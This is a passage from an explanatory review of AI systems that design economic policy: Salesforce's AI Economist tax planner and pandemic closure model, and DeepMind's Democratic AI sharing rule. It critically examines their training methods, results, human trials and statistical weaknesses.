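Saez's analysis assumes that the government sets taxes once and each person chooses once how much to work. It also assumes that one person's choice doesn't affect another's income, which is untrue in an economy where gatherers depend on a builder to buy their wood.

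### Training in stages

The planner and the agents learn at the same time, which can go badly wrong, as the previous section showed. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by introducing the difficulties one at a time.

For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the penalty for labour starts low and rises gradually. An untrained agent acts at random, so most of its actions take effort and earn nothing. Under the 2020 labour settings, an agent that moved at every step would use 210 units of labour in one run. It could improve its score by standing still, but then it would never discover that building houses earns money.

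Taxes begin in the second stage, which lasts another billion steps. The highest rate the planner may set starts low and rises to 100 per cent. In 2020, it started at 10 per cent and reached 100 after 54 million steps. During this period, the training algorithm also gives the planner a large bonus for acting randomly, a technique called entropy regularisation. The agents therefore face many different tax schedules and learn how to respond to each.

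The bonus then shrinks, and after roughly 30 million steps the planner begins to favour rates that raise social welfare. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve because the agents had not yet learned to respond sensibly, so the change in welfare after a tax change revealed little about the tax. For example, if inexperienced agents stopped working whenever rates were high, the planner would learn to avoid high rates even if better-trained agents would keep working under them.

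Even with these precautions, welfare fell during training as the random taxes came in, then swung widely for some time before rising above its level under the other tax systems.

### A check against a known answer

Before turning to the trading economy, Zheng and colleagues tested the method in a setting where the Saez formula should be right. They simulated 100 agents who each choose once how many hours to work. An agent with hourly wage $\nu$ who works $l$ hours earns $\nu l$, pays tax on it, gets an equal share of the revenue and loses utility $c\,l^{\delta}$ from the effort.

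This economy suits the formula well because the elasticity is the same for everybody at every tax rate, and nobody's hours affect anybody else's wage. An agent works until the effort of one more hour equals the after-tax pay for it, or $c\,\delta\,l^{\delta-1}=(1-\tau)\nu$, so the elasticity is $1/(\delta-1)$. If $\delta$ is 2, the elasticity is 1, as it was for the worker in the earlier examples.

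The planner learned a schedule close to the one from the formula, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant over five runs. Both did much better than no tax or a version of the US federal schedule. This is good evidence that the method can find a known optimum, but it doesn't establish that the planner also finds the optimum in the trading economy, where the optimum is unknown.

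### Results in the trading economy

Zheng and colleagues compared four tax systems in Gather-Trade-Build: no tax, the 2018 US federal rates (10 to 37 per cent), the Saez formula and the trained planner. The agents learned under each system. In the basic layout, an open map with four connected areas, the planner improved on the Saez tax by at least these amounts:

| Goal | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
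| Weighted utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers also ran four versions of a ten-agent map divided by water, where only some agents could reach the half with both wood and stone. The planner had the highest average score on every map for both goals. The differences were statistically significant except on one divided map, where the planner did not clearly beat the US schedule on equality times productivity.

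The US tax schedule often scored higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents, so the planner's lead over the best alternative was sometimes smaller than its lead over the Saez tax.

The untaxed economy always had the most output and the least equality. In the 2020 experiments, the learned tax raised equality by 47 per cent compared with no tax and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so equality multiplied by productivity rose by about 31 per cent.

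The learned tax's advantage over the Saez tax came partly through the market for materials. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues found that under the Saez tax the most skilled builder spent more time gathering its own wood and stone, so it built less and bought less from the other agents. Under the learned tax the builder kept buying, and these purchases moved money to poorer agents before any tax was due. The pattern was similar in the 2022 experiments, where agents with low building skill earned 9 per cent more from trade under the learned tax, and the most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the others through taxes.

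### The learned schedule

On the open map with four agents, the planner set its highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the schedule neither progressive nor regressive.

Tacchetti and colleagues write in their review that marginal rates were above 50 per cent at all incomes and reached 80 per cent on lower incomes, which they call regressive and unlikely to be politically acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' description of low rates outside the brackets that the planner raised, even though the computer scientist David Parkes co-wrote both papers. The review doesn't specify which map or goal it refers to.

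High marginal rates on low incomes do not necessarily make poor agents worse off, because every agent gets an equal share of the revenue. Suppose four agents earn 50, 50, 100 and 600 coins and all pay 60 per cent. The tax raises 480 coins and each agent gets back 120, so an agent that earned 50 pays 30 and gains 90 overall. High earners also pay the lower brackets' rates on the first part of their income. However, poorer agents have little reason to earn more, since they would keep only a small part of any extra income.

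When rates fall as income rises, agents can also lower their tax by bunching their income into some years. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first 160 coins and 20 per cent above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 96 a year, or 192 in total. If it earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second, it pays only 128. If the two rates were swapped, bunching would raise its total tax from 64 to 128. In the simulations, high earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income under both the Saez tax and the learned tax, but not under the US schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner lost some revenue as a result, but still collected more than any of the other systems.

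Repeated training on the same map with the same goal produced similar tax schedules. The typical difference between schedules for different maps or goals was almost four times as large. On the divided maps, the planner taxed income from 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 when the two most skilled agents had access to both materials, and at higher rates when they did not.

Zheng and colleagues say the simulations are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. They see the differences as evidence that the planner adapts to its circumstances, which is reasonable if a government's simulator matches its country. But the differences also mean that a mistake about who has access to which resources could reverse the ranking of two tax rates.

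### Does it improve on economic theory?

Zheng and colleagues claimed in their 2021 abstract that the AI Economist accounted for interactions and changes in behaviour "more accurately than economic theory". They dropped those words from the journal abstract but still concluded that the Saez tax is suboptimal when the economy changes over time and people interact.

The paper's best evidence concerns the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. On the open map with four agents, only the most skilled builder ever earned that much, but raising the rate also made the two least skilled agents poorer. The builder worked less and bought fewer materials, so prices and sales fell. The Saez formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that a person's response to the rate affects only that person's income.

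Estimates of elasticity point to the same omission. Zheng and colleagues imposed a range of flat taxes and measured how total income changed, as an economist might, and got an elasticity of about 0.87. But when they tried different values in the formula, the tax worked best with an elasticity of about 3. They attribute much of the gap to interactions between agents. This makes sense, because assuming a higher elasticity lowers every rate, which partly makes up for the harm to gatherers. The correction is crude, though, because it lowers even the rates that do little damage to anyone else.

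So the formula leaves out something important, but the size of the error depends on the size of the economy. With four agents, one builder does most of the buying and can move the price of wood by itself. No single buyer could do so in a large economy, although a tax could still lower the price if it led all high earners to buy less. The planner's gain in weighted utility fell from 8 per cent with four agents to 2 per cent with ten. This fits the idea that the small market exaggerates the effect, though the ten-agent map was also larger.

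The comparison also favoured the planner because Zheng and colleagues trained it separately for each goal, while the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities and was never meant to maximise equality times productivity. They acknowledged this in 2020, but said the formula still tended to improve that measure. They also noted that they had set the formula's weights as if an extra coin added the same utility for everyone, although the simulated agents value coins less as they grow richer. In 2022 they chose the best elasticity for each goal, but this gave the formula only one number to adjust, while the planner had seven tax rates and could change them every year in response to the state of the economy.

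The four systems compared did not include a fixed schedule of seven rates found by searching in the simulator. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from better rates on average and how much from changing them every year. A legislature choosing between one schedule and the whole network would need to know this.

The simulation makes many simplifying assumptions, although Zheng and colleagues write that "AI techniques do not require simplifying assumptions". Their method removes the need for assumptions that make equations solvable, but the designer still has to assume what the economy is like. In this one, agents live on a grid, earn money only from houses and materials, and never retire or fall ill. The government spends nothing on schools or roads. Because the researchers adjusted skills, labour costs and the utility function to make incomes under the US tax roughly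 match the 2018 US distribution, that resemblance is no evidence that the rest of the model is right.

Yang and colleagues' planner also did better than their reconstruction of the AI Economist. If the reconstruction was faithful, training had not found the best available tax in their smaller economy, even by the AI Economist's own measure. Such comparisons need caution because, as Rawat points out, small programming choices can decide whether reinforcement learning settles on a good solution or fails altogether.

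### The trial with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people. They recruited US-based participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Groups of four played a version of the game for five minutes at a time, once under each of the four tax systems, in random order. Participants got $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game. On average, they were paid $11.26 for about half an hour.

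The learned tax in the trial was a fixed schedule, which the researchers named "Camelback" after its shape. It taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins at higher rates than the other systems did. The researchers picked it from several learned schedules that had done at least as well as the other taxes in simulation, and did not train it further on human data. People earned less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided the income boundaries by three to keep every bracket in use.

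In the first of two batches of games, the researchers formed new groups between games from whoever was available. In the second, the same four people stayed together. The researchers excluded games in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total, because they suspected connection problems or idle players.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants before exclusions | 58 | 57 |
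| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games excluded | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome reported | Equality times productivity | Weighted utility |
| Camelback did significantly better than | No tax | All three other systems |

In the human trial, Camelback did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, which Zheng and colleagues had trained the planner to maximise. The paper's text also reports that Camelback did better than the US schedule on this measure, but the caption beside the results reports statistical significance only against no tax. Camelback did significantly better than every alternative on weighted utility, which was not the planner's training goal.

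Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal" in a footnote but don't explain why. The mixed result alone could justify that description, and the trial's design gives several more reasons for it.

The largest problem is that people couldn't trade, because the researchers tried several trading screens and found none easy enough to use. But trade is their main explanation for why the planner beats the Saez formula. Without it, players could still compete for wood and stone or get in each other's way, but a tax on the builder could no longer reduce what gatherers earned from sales. If their explanation is right, we would expect the planner to roughly tie with the formula on equality times productivity, so the tie is little evidence of whether the planner's advantage in simulation would carry over to people.

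To help participants decide how much to work, the screen also showed how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year. Zheng and colleagues found that this made results less variable, which is useful in a small experiment. But such a trial should in large part test how people respond to taxes without this help. Even with it, many participants scored lower than the simulated agents. Some blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

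The statistics raise further doubts. In the first batch, the researchers compared each participant's average result under different taxes, as if participants were independent. But equality times productivity is a result for the whole group, so all four players in a game have the same score, and 58 participants provide much less evidence than 58 separate games would. In the second batch, the researchers avoided this problem by comparing groups, but 68 games at four games per group means only 17 groups before exclusions. Excluding games with low output is also risky, because a tax that discourages work could cause low output.

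The journal version of 2022 leaves the human trial out, so its results rest entirely on simulated agents.

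## Closures and subsidies learned on a model of the US pandemic

In 2021, Trott, Srinivasa, Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce moved the AI Economist from an invented economy to one fitted to real data. They trained simulated US governors to decide how strictly to close their states during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a federal planner to decide how much to pay residents in support. Their paper, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, lists what such a method would need before it could help with real policy, including real data, rules that people can understand, and results that hold up when the simulation differs from the world.

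### Governors who learn and residents who don't

Each of the 50 states and Washington, DC, has its own epidemic, based on the standard SIR model. This model divides people into those who can still catch the disease (susceptible), those who are infected, and those who have recovered or died. If $S$ of a state's $N$ people are susceptible and $I$ are infected, the number of new infections per day is

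$$\beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}$$

where $\beta$ measures how easily the disease spreads. Suppose people stay infectious for 14 days on average and $\beta$ is 0.2. Early in the outbreak, each infected person passes the disease to 2.8 others, so cases grow. If closures reduce $\beta$ to 0.06, each infected person passes it to only 0.84 others and the outbreak shrinks.

In the Salesforce model, $\beta$ depends on how strict a state's closures were some weeks earlier. Unemployment rises after a state tightens its closures and falls as the effect fades. The team fitted both relationships to state records of deaths, unemployment and closures, measuring strictness with a University of Oxford index. The simulated pandemic begins on 22 March 2020 and lasts 540 days.

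A governor picks one of ten levels of strictness for closures and keeps it for at least 28 days. Every 90 days, the federal planner sets the payments to residents. These payments add to federal debt, but also make each dollar of lost output matter less to a state, which gives its governor more reason to choose stricter closures.

The learners at both levels are governments. Fitted equations represent the residents, which leaves the model more exposed to the Lucas critique than the tax simulation was, even though it more closely resembles a real country.

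### Working out what each state wanted

To score an outcome, the planner needs to know how much a death counts against a lost job. The team gave each state a welfare function of the form

$$W=\alpha H+(1-\alpha)E$$

where $H$ is a health index that falls with deaths, $E$ is an economic index that rises with output and subsidies, and $\alpha$ is the weight on health. Rather than choose $\alpha$ themselves, they inferred it from what each state had done. They assumed that its past closures were the best way to pursue its goals, then looked for the weight that would make this true.

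The logic is easier to see in dollars. Suppose a simulator predicts these results for one state over a year:

| Closures | Deaths | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Medium | 6,000 | $22 billion |
| Strict | 4,000 | $42 billion |

Going from loose to medium closures costs $12 billion and saves 4,000 lives, or $3 million per life. Going from medium to strict costs another $20 billion and saves 2,000 more lives, or $10 million per life. If the governor chose medium closures because they best fit her priorities, she must value a life at between $3 million and $10 million.

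This answer depends on the simulator being accurate. If closures save only half as many lives as it predicts, because people would have stayed at home anyway, the same choice implies a value of between $6 million and $20 million. If the planner uses the faulty simulator both to infer the governor's values and to choose a policy, the two errors can cancel, and it will recommend medium closures again. But a planner is useful only when it recommends something the state hasn't already done, and then there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

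Treating past choices as optimal also confuses mistakes with preferences. A governor might have ordered too few closures because she misjudged the virus, lacked the legal power to order more, or gave in to a lobby. The method would infer that her state places a low value on health, and the planner would then set policy on that basis, even though residents may never have shared that priority.

This assumption is also in tension with the project's main result. If a state's closures had been the best available for its inferred goals, no learned rule could have improved on them. The improvement could mean that the weight accounts for how strict a governor was on average but not for her timing, which may have been poor. It could also mean that she cared about something the model leaves out, such as schooling, or that the model is wrong. It isn't possible to tell from the welfare score which explanation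 is right.

### Fewer deaths, in simulation

The team reported that the learned rules significantly improved welfare compared with the policies governments had followed. Zheng and colleagues gave their boldest figures in an award entry to the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, a body under the auspices of UNESCO. They claimed that the system's closures and subsidies cut deaths "by 3x" compared with US policies run in the same simulation, with similar unemployment over two years. They gave no range of uncertainty.

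In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues write more cautiously that the system found a policy predicted to minimise deaths without an undue fall in employment. "Undue" allows for some job losses, and the welfare score can still rise if enough lives are saved to outweigh them. Tacchetti and colleagues also note that the system, like real governments, responded strongly at first and then relaxed.

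If US governments could have cut deaths by two-thirds with almost no additional job losses, they made very large avoidable errors. This is possible, because closing early can prevent many infections for each week of closure. But the learned rules had the benefit of hindsight. The team trained them on many repetitions of a simulated pandemic, using an estimate of its contagiousness and a fixed schedule for vaccines. If vaccines are certain to arrive in January, strict closures in November are worthwhile, because most of the people they protect will avoid infection until they are vaccinated. In March 2020, governors did not know whether or when a vaccine would arrive.

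### A rule short enough to read

The tax planner was a neural network, and its designers could not explain its choices intuitively. For the pandemic, the team used log-linear rules, which are much simpler. For each possible action, such a rule multiplies each input, like the number of infections, by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score.

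With two actions, the whole rule can fit on one line. Suppose $x$ is the number of new cases per thousand people, and the rule is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{strict})}{P(\text{loose})}=-1+2x$$

The probability of strict closures is 27 per cent with no cases, 73 per cent at one case per thousand and 95 per cent at two. Anyone can see how much more likely strict closures become as cases rise. A legislature could debate the coefficient of 2 on cases in a way that it could not debate the weights of a large network.

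The team found that rules that performed well responded strongly to changes in recoveries and vaccinations. One possible explanation is that closures become less useful as more people become immune. But the total number of people who have recovered or been vaccinated can only go up, so within a single pandemic it also tracks the passage of time. A rule that relaxes closures as this total rises may have worked just because the simulated danger had passed by a certain month. The two explanations would lead to different results in a pandemic with a different timetable. The rule's weights are enough to predict what it will do, but finding out why it worked takes further tests.

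### Wrong numbers and missing causes

The team also found that the rules still performed well in simulations where infection rates were higher or lower than estimated. This matters because the estimates are uncertain. Testing misses many cases, so modellers often infer infections from deaths. If they assume that 2 per cent of infected people die when the true figure is 1 per cent, they will count only half of the past infections and underestimate how many people are already immune. An earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020), warned that the many free parameters in its own simulator could "dramatically affect its behavior". Its developers said that anyone using the simulator for real decisions would have to calibrate it to local history with help from local experts.

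Such tests change the model's numbers but not its assumptions about cause and effect. In the Salesforce model, only closures make people avoid one another, and closures account for the rise in unemployment. In reality, people also stayed home because they were afraid. Goolsbee and Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared customer visits to similar businesses across boundaries where only one side had a shelter-in-place order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. The fall began before the orders and closely followed the number of local deaths. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

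A model that attributed the whole fall in visits to closures would overstate their effect more than eightfold. That figure doesn't apply directly to unemployment, which the Salesforce model tracks, but the same kind of error would lead the planner to overestimate both the jobs that closures eliminate and the infections they prevent. The first error favors looser restrictions and the second favors stricter ones, so the recommended strictness could be too high or too low.

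More data of the same kind would not necessarily solve this problem, because fear and closures began together. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pangallo, Aleta and colleagues, 2023) models the New York area with 416,442 simulated residents who spend less when they fear infection. The researchers chose the strength of this fear to match the first wave, but warn that the fitted value mixes the effects of caution and closures. No data exist for New York without closures, so they also tested one tenth of the fitted value and ten times the fitted value.

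In the model, closing all non-essential industries rather than none raised unemployment by 64 per cent and reduced deaths by 35 per cent. With those industries closed, a tenfold increase in fear of infection raised unemployment by another 40 per cent and halved deaths. Voluntary caution therefore involves much the same trade-off as closures, and a government that lifts closures can't be sure the jobs will return.

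Pangallo and colleagues also found a better option that the Salesforce governors could not choose. Closing only industries that deal with customers in person, such as restaurants and entertainment, led to 4 per cent more deaths but 36 per cent less unemployment than closing everything non-essential. The Salesforce model has one scale of strictness, so a governor cannot keep restaurants shut and factories open. A statewide average also hides differences between groups of workers. In the New York model, low-income workers faced the sharpest trade-off because so many of them work with customers.

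The Salesforce model simulates each state's epidemic separately. Infected travellers cannot cross state lines, so a state that stays open does no harm to its neighbours. In reality it can, and preventing that harm is one of the best reasons for a federal government to pay states to close. The model therefore probably understates what subsidies can achieve.

Fitting the model to data still had advantages over the tax simulation. Public records track strictness, deaths and unemployment, so other researchers can check the model's predictions, whereas the price of wood in the tax simulation has no real-world counterpart. States also closed at different times, which gives some evidence of what closures do. But a model that reproduces what happened under past policies may still be wrong about policies that nobody tried, which the planner has to evaluate.

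### No endorsement, and no later test

The team described the project as a proof of concept. Salesforce states that the simulations "are not designed to inform, evaluate, or develop real-world policy", and that the data may not capture effects on marginalised groups. Before publication, it commissioned an outside assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that a simulation lends "a veneer of precision and objectivity" to its recommendations. The assessors also feared that officials might adjust the parameters until the simulation supported what they already wanted. The weight on health would make this easy, since officials could change it slightly to justify either an earlier reopening or a longer closure.

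In response, Salesforce left interactive controls out of its public demonstration so that visitors could not try out policies. It also required anyone who wanted the code to state their intended use and accept a code of conduct. In the award entry, however, Zheng and colleagues wrote that the pandemic simulation had fitted past outcomes well and "holds significant promise in improving social welfare in the real world". A good fit to past outcomes is weak support for that claim, for the reasons above. Salesforce closed the project's code repository to further changes on 6 November 2023, according to the release page for *Foundation + AI Economist*.

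No published study appears to have compared the system's recommendations with later outcomes. A direct test is impossible because no state followed them. Researchers could, however, enter into the model the closures that states adopted after the period used to fit it, and check whether it predicts the deaths and unemployment that followed. Much of the material for this exists in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023), which covers US states up to the end of July 2022.

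In *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Irons and Raftery (2025) reexamined what US states should have done in 2020. They estimated the costs of infections and restrictions in each state and used these estimates to assess the measures. This method doesn't assume that governors chose well, but it still requires someone to decide what value to place on a life.

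The nearest thing to a comparison with real decisions concerns a different system. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on data from 186 countries and compared it with what governments had done. After 100 simulated weeks, the planner scored about 12.5 per cent of the population on a measure that rewards fewer infections and deaths and more recoveries, against 9.5 per cent for governments. They stress that this result holds only within their simplified model, and that real governments had more measures available and faced more constraints.

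The planner never chose a strict lockdown, which is odd because its score included no economic cost. If strict lockdowns reduced infections in the model, it should have used them freely. A likely explanation is that governments imposed strict lockdowns when outbreaks were at their worst, so the lockdowns appear in the records alongside rising deaths. A planner trained on such records can treat lockdowns as a cause of the outbreaks that prompted them.

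## Democratic AI: a sharing rule trained to win votes

The tax planner and the pandemic planner each maximised a welfare formula that researchers had chosen or inferred. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes instead. The team, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a neural network to divide a common fund among four players in the way that would win the most votes from them.

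### Four players and a common fund

In each round of the game, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount (2, 4, 6 or 8 coins, depending on the group). In some groups all four receive 10. Players privately decide how many coins to put into the fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides all of it among the players. A game lasts ten rounds, and the number of coins each player receives at the start of a round stays the same throughout. This is a version of the public goods game, which economists have long used to study cooperation.

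Koster and colleagues compared three rules that the referee might follow. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives players back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at what share of their endowment players put in, on the principle that people are accountable for what they do but not for the advantages they start with. If player $i$ has $e_i$ coins and contributes $c_i$, and total contributions are $C$, the liberal egalitarian payout is

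$$y_i = 1.6\,C\,\frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the players put in 5, 4, 4 and 4. Contributions total 17, so the fund grows to 27.2. The richer player gave half of her endowment and the others gave all of theirs, so the liberal egalitarian rule pays her half as much as each of them.

| Rule | Payout to richer player | With the 5 coins she kept | Payout to each poorer player |
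|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who gave it gets only 0.4 back. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, even though the group earns most when everyone gives everything. The libertarian rule removes this conflict because players get back more than they give. But it does nothing about inequality, and a player with 10 coins can still earn two and a half times as much as one with 4.

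The liberal egalitarian rule has a less obvious weakness, which is that the richer player can lose coins by contributing. When the poorer players give all they have, she ends the round with 10 coins if she gives nothing, 8.9 if she gives 5 and 8.8 if she gives all 10. If she gives nothing, the fund lacks its largest possible contributor.

People's behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 participants, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to give more, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less.

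### Training on copies of the players

Koster and colleagues trained behavioural clones on 4,809 games that people had played in earlier trials, under various rules and endowments. Each clone used everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts so far to predict how many coins one player would give next. Four clones could then play a whole game without people.

The clones also had to vote. In the trials, the best predictor of people's votes was how much the fund had paid them relative to their endowment. Let $d$ be the difference between two rules in a player's total payout over ten rounds, divided by her endowment. The clone votes for the first rule with probability

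$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,d}}$$

A player with 4 coins a round has an 80 per cent chance of voting for the first rule if it would give her 4 more coins in total. The richer player needs 10 more coins to be equally likely to vote for it. The formula ignores coins that players keep for themselves, so a richer player who gave nothing and got nothing back would count as badly treated, even if she finished with more money than anyone else.

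The sharing rule was a second neural network that took in the current round's endowments and contributions and produced four shares that added up to 1. In each of 10,000 training steps, clones played 512 games under this network and 512 under a rival rule, and then voted. To find a strong rival, the team had built a family of rules that blend the three principles in different proportions and held simulated elections between them. The liberal egalitarian rule won, though it received only 53 per cent of the clones' votes against the libertarian one.

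As with the worker in the earlier tax example, a change in the rule has a direct effect and an effect through behaviour. It changes what the fund pays for given contributions, and this changes what the clones give in later rounds. If $J$ is the number of votes and $\phi$ the numbers that define the rule, the training algorithm estimates

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[J]}{d\phi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}+J\sum_i\sum_{t=2}^{10}\frac{\partial \log p(c_i^t)}{\partial \phi}\right]$$

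where $p(c_i^t)$ is the probability with which clone $i$ chose its contribution in round $t$. The second term favours changes to the rule that make clones more likely to choose contributions that went with many votes. The sum starts at round 2 because players make their first contribution before they have seen the rule at work.

The clones react to payouts during a game but don't learn between games, which makes training more stable. Because the clones imitate how people played under earlier rules, the team tested its learned rules on new people, added those games to the data and trained again.

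### The elections

For the final test, Koster and colleagues recruited 2,508 new participants online. Each group of four played ten practice rounds in which the fund was always split equally, then ten rounds under each of two referees, known only as A and B. One referee used a preset rule and the other used the rule the network had learned (DeepMind, 2022). The players weren't told either rule and had to work it out from what they were paid.

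Players then voted for the referee they wanted for four more paid rounds. A lottery picked the referee, and each referee's chance of being picked equalled its share of the votes. If three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75 per cent chance of getting A. Each vote moved that chance by 25 percentage points regardless of how the others voted, so players had no reason to vote against their real preference.

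The learned rule won a majority of all votes against each of the three rivals:

| Rival | All votes | Equal groups | Richer players in unequal groups | Poorer players in unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 71% | 44% | 72% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 62% | 22% | 77% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 65% | 56% | 50% |

The overall percentages come from the text of Koster and colleagues' paper. The other columns are calculated from the counts in its charts, which include fewer votes in the libertarian contest and would put the learned rule at 62.8 per cent in that contest.

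When the AI's rule was put to a vote against the libertarian rule, almost four in five of the richer players chose the libertarian rule, but poorer players outnumbered richer ones three to one. A rule trained to win votes can lose a minority of this size and still win.

The comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule matters most because it was the strongest rival and the one the network had trained against. The learned rule's overall win against it depended heavily on the groups where everyone had 10 coins. In the unequal groups, the learned rule received 711 of 1,372 votes, or 51.8 per cent, a margin that could be due to chance. Koster and colleagues report a reliable win at moderate inequality, where the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins and the learned rule got 54.5 per cent. Where the poorer players had 2 or 4 coins, it got 47.4 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. (The counts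 in the chart give 48.8 per cent, which doesn't change the conclusion.) In the most unequal groups, 59 per cent of the poorer players preferred the liberal egalitarian rule, while 61 per cent of the richer players preferred the learned one.

When everyone has the same endowment, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, since both return 1.6 coins for each coin given. The learned rule therefore beat the same opponent in two separate samples, by similar margins, which is good evidence that people preferred it. Its best result against its strongest rival came in these groups, where there was no inequality to correct. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, explain that the learned rule overpaid players who gave generously, presumably so that they would learn sooner that giving was worthwhile.

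After voting, the players answered a short survey about the two referees. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint that the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee she expected to be better for her personally. Views about fairness and cooperation also predicted votes, but much less strongly.

### What the network learned

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to draw as a chart. One axis shows the richer player's contribution, the other shows the average contribution of the poorer players, and colour shows how much of the fund goes to the richer player.

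The rule in the chart is close to the liberal egalitarian one, because it pays people according to what they give relative to their means. The main difference is that players got almost nothing back unless they put in about half of their endowment. The richer player in the worked round, who gave 5 of her 10 coins, would be right at that threshold.

This penalty has to depend on what other players give, because the network always pays out the whole fund and treats players with the same endowment and contribution alike. If four players with 10 coins each put in only 1, each would get a quarter of the fund, or 1.6 coins, even though all had given far less than half their coins. A player who gives little loses out only when others give more, and the others receive what she forfeits. Koster and colleagues note that this creates a strong incentive for players to compete by contributing.

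Koster and colleagues describe the rule as combining ideas from across the political spectrum, since it redistributes towards people who start with less but penalises free riders. It is easy to put into words, which is unusual for a rule learned by a neural network. Players rated it as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which Koster and colleagues admit is odd. Equal shares are about as predictable as a rule can be, so the ratings may partly reflect which referee the players liked.

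### A rule trained on rational agents

Recording thousands of games is expensive, so the team also tested whether they could do without human data. They trained a second network in the same way but replaced the clones with agents programmed to increase their own returns. Each agent starts at a random level of generosity. After every round, its generosity shifts slightly in whichever direction would have raised its own return if nobody else had changed. This update uses the exact sharing rule, and the agents vote by the same formula as the clones.

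When endowments were unequal, the second network learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the group earned less in total than under the rule trained on clones. In a vote among 736 new participants, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule trained on clones.

However, the poorer players split almost evenly between the two rules where they had 2 or 4 coins. The clone-trained rule led because of the richer players, 68 per cent of whom voted for it. In groups with equal endowments, the two rules behaved almost identically and the vote was a tie.

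Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because these agents are rational only in a limited sense: they consider small changes but never large ones. Suppose each of the three poorer players gives all 4 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule. A richer agent that gives 9 coins ends the round with 8.75, and one that gives 10 ends with 8.80. An agent that starts at 9 would move up to 10 and stay there, although it could have had 10 coins by giving nothing. A person can try giving nothing, and agents that could do the same might have led the network to a less extreme rule.

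The Good Shepherd mechanism, described earlier and developed by some of the same researchers, is a counterexample. It learned entirely from simulated learners and still outperformed standard formulas with real people in a very similar game. But its goal was total welfare, so it was not rewarded for sacrificing one player to please the other three.

### Against human referees

The last experiment tested whether people could do better than the network. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players as referees and trained them for up to an hour. The referees completed a tutorial and a quiz, then divided the fund in three full games with clones, learning after each game how many votes they had won. In the real games, they earned £2 per vote. The team slowed the network's responses to a human pace so that players would not favour it just for its speed.

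All of these games used endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, one of the settings in which the learned rule had done poorly. In the published article, 62.4 per cent of players preferred the learned rule to the human referee. An earlier preprint gives 63.3 per cent, and the vote count in both versions, 138 of 219, is 63.0 per cent. Support again came mainly from the poorer players, 69 per cent of whom preferred the learned rule, compared with 45 per cent of the richer players.

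The human referees responded less than the network did to what people gave. They were reluctant to leave the richer player with a low payout, and they did not pay the poorer players enough for giving most of the little they had. Unlike the network, a referee could remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds, but this did not make up for the difference.

The network beat referees who were amateurs and had to make a fresh decision every round. Each referee had practised on three games and a short refresher, while the network had practised on about five million simulated games under its own rule. Koster and colleagues still consider the referees a strong comparison, because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. The liberal egalitarian formula is a better test of human design, and with these endowments it lost to the network by only 172 votes to 160.

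### Starting from a random rule

The first version of Democratic AI relied on researchers to choose the family of rules from which the rival came and to write the formula for how clones vote. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for both.

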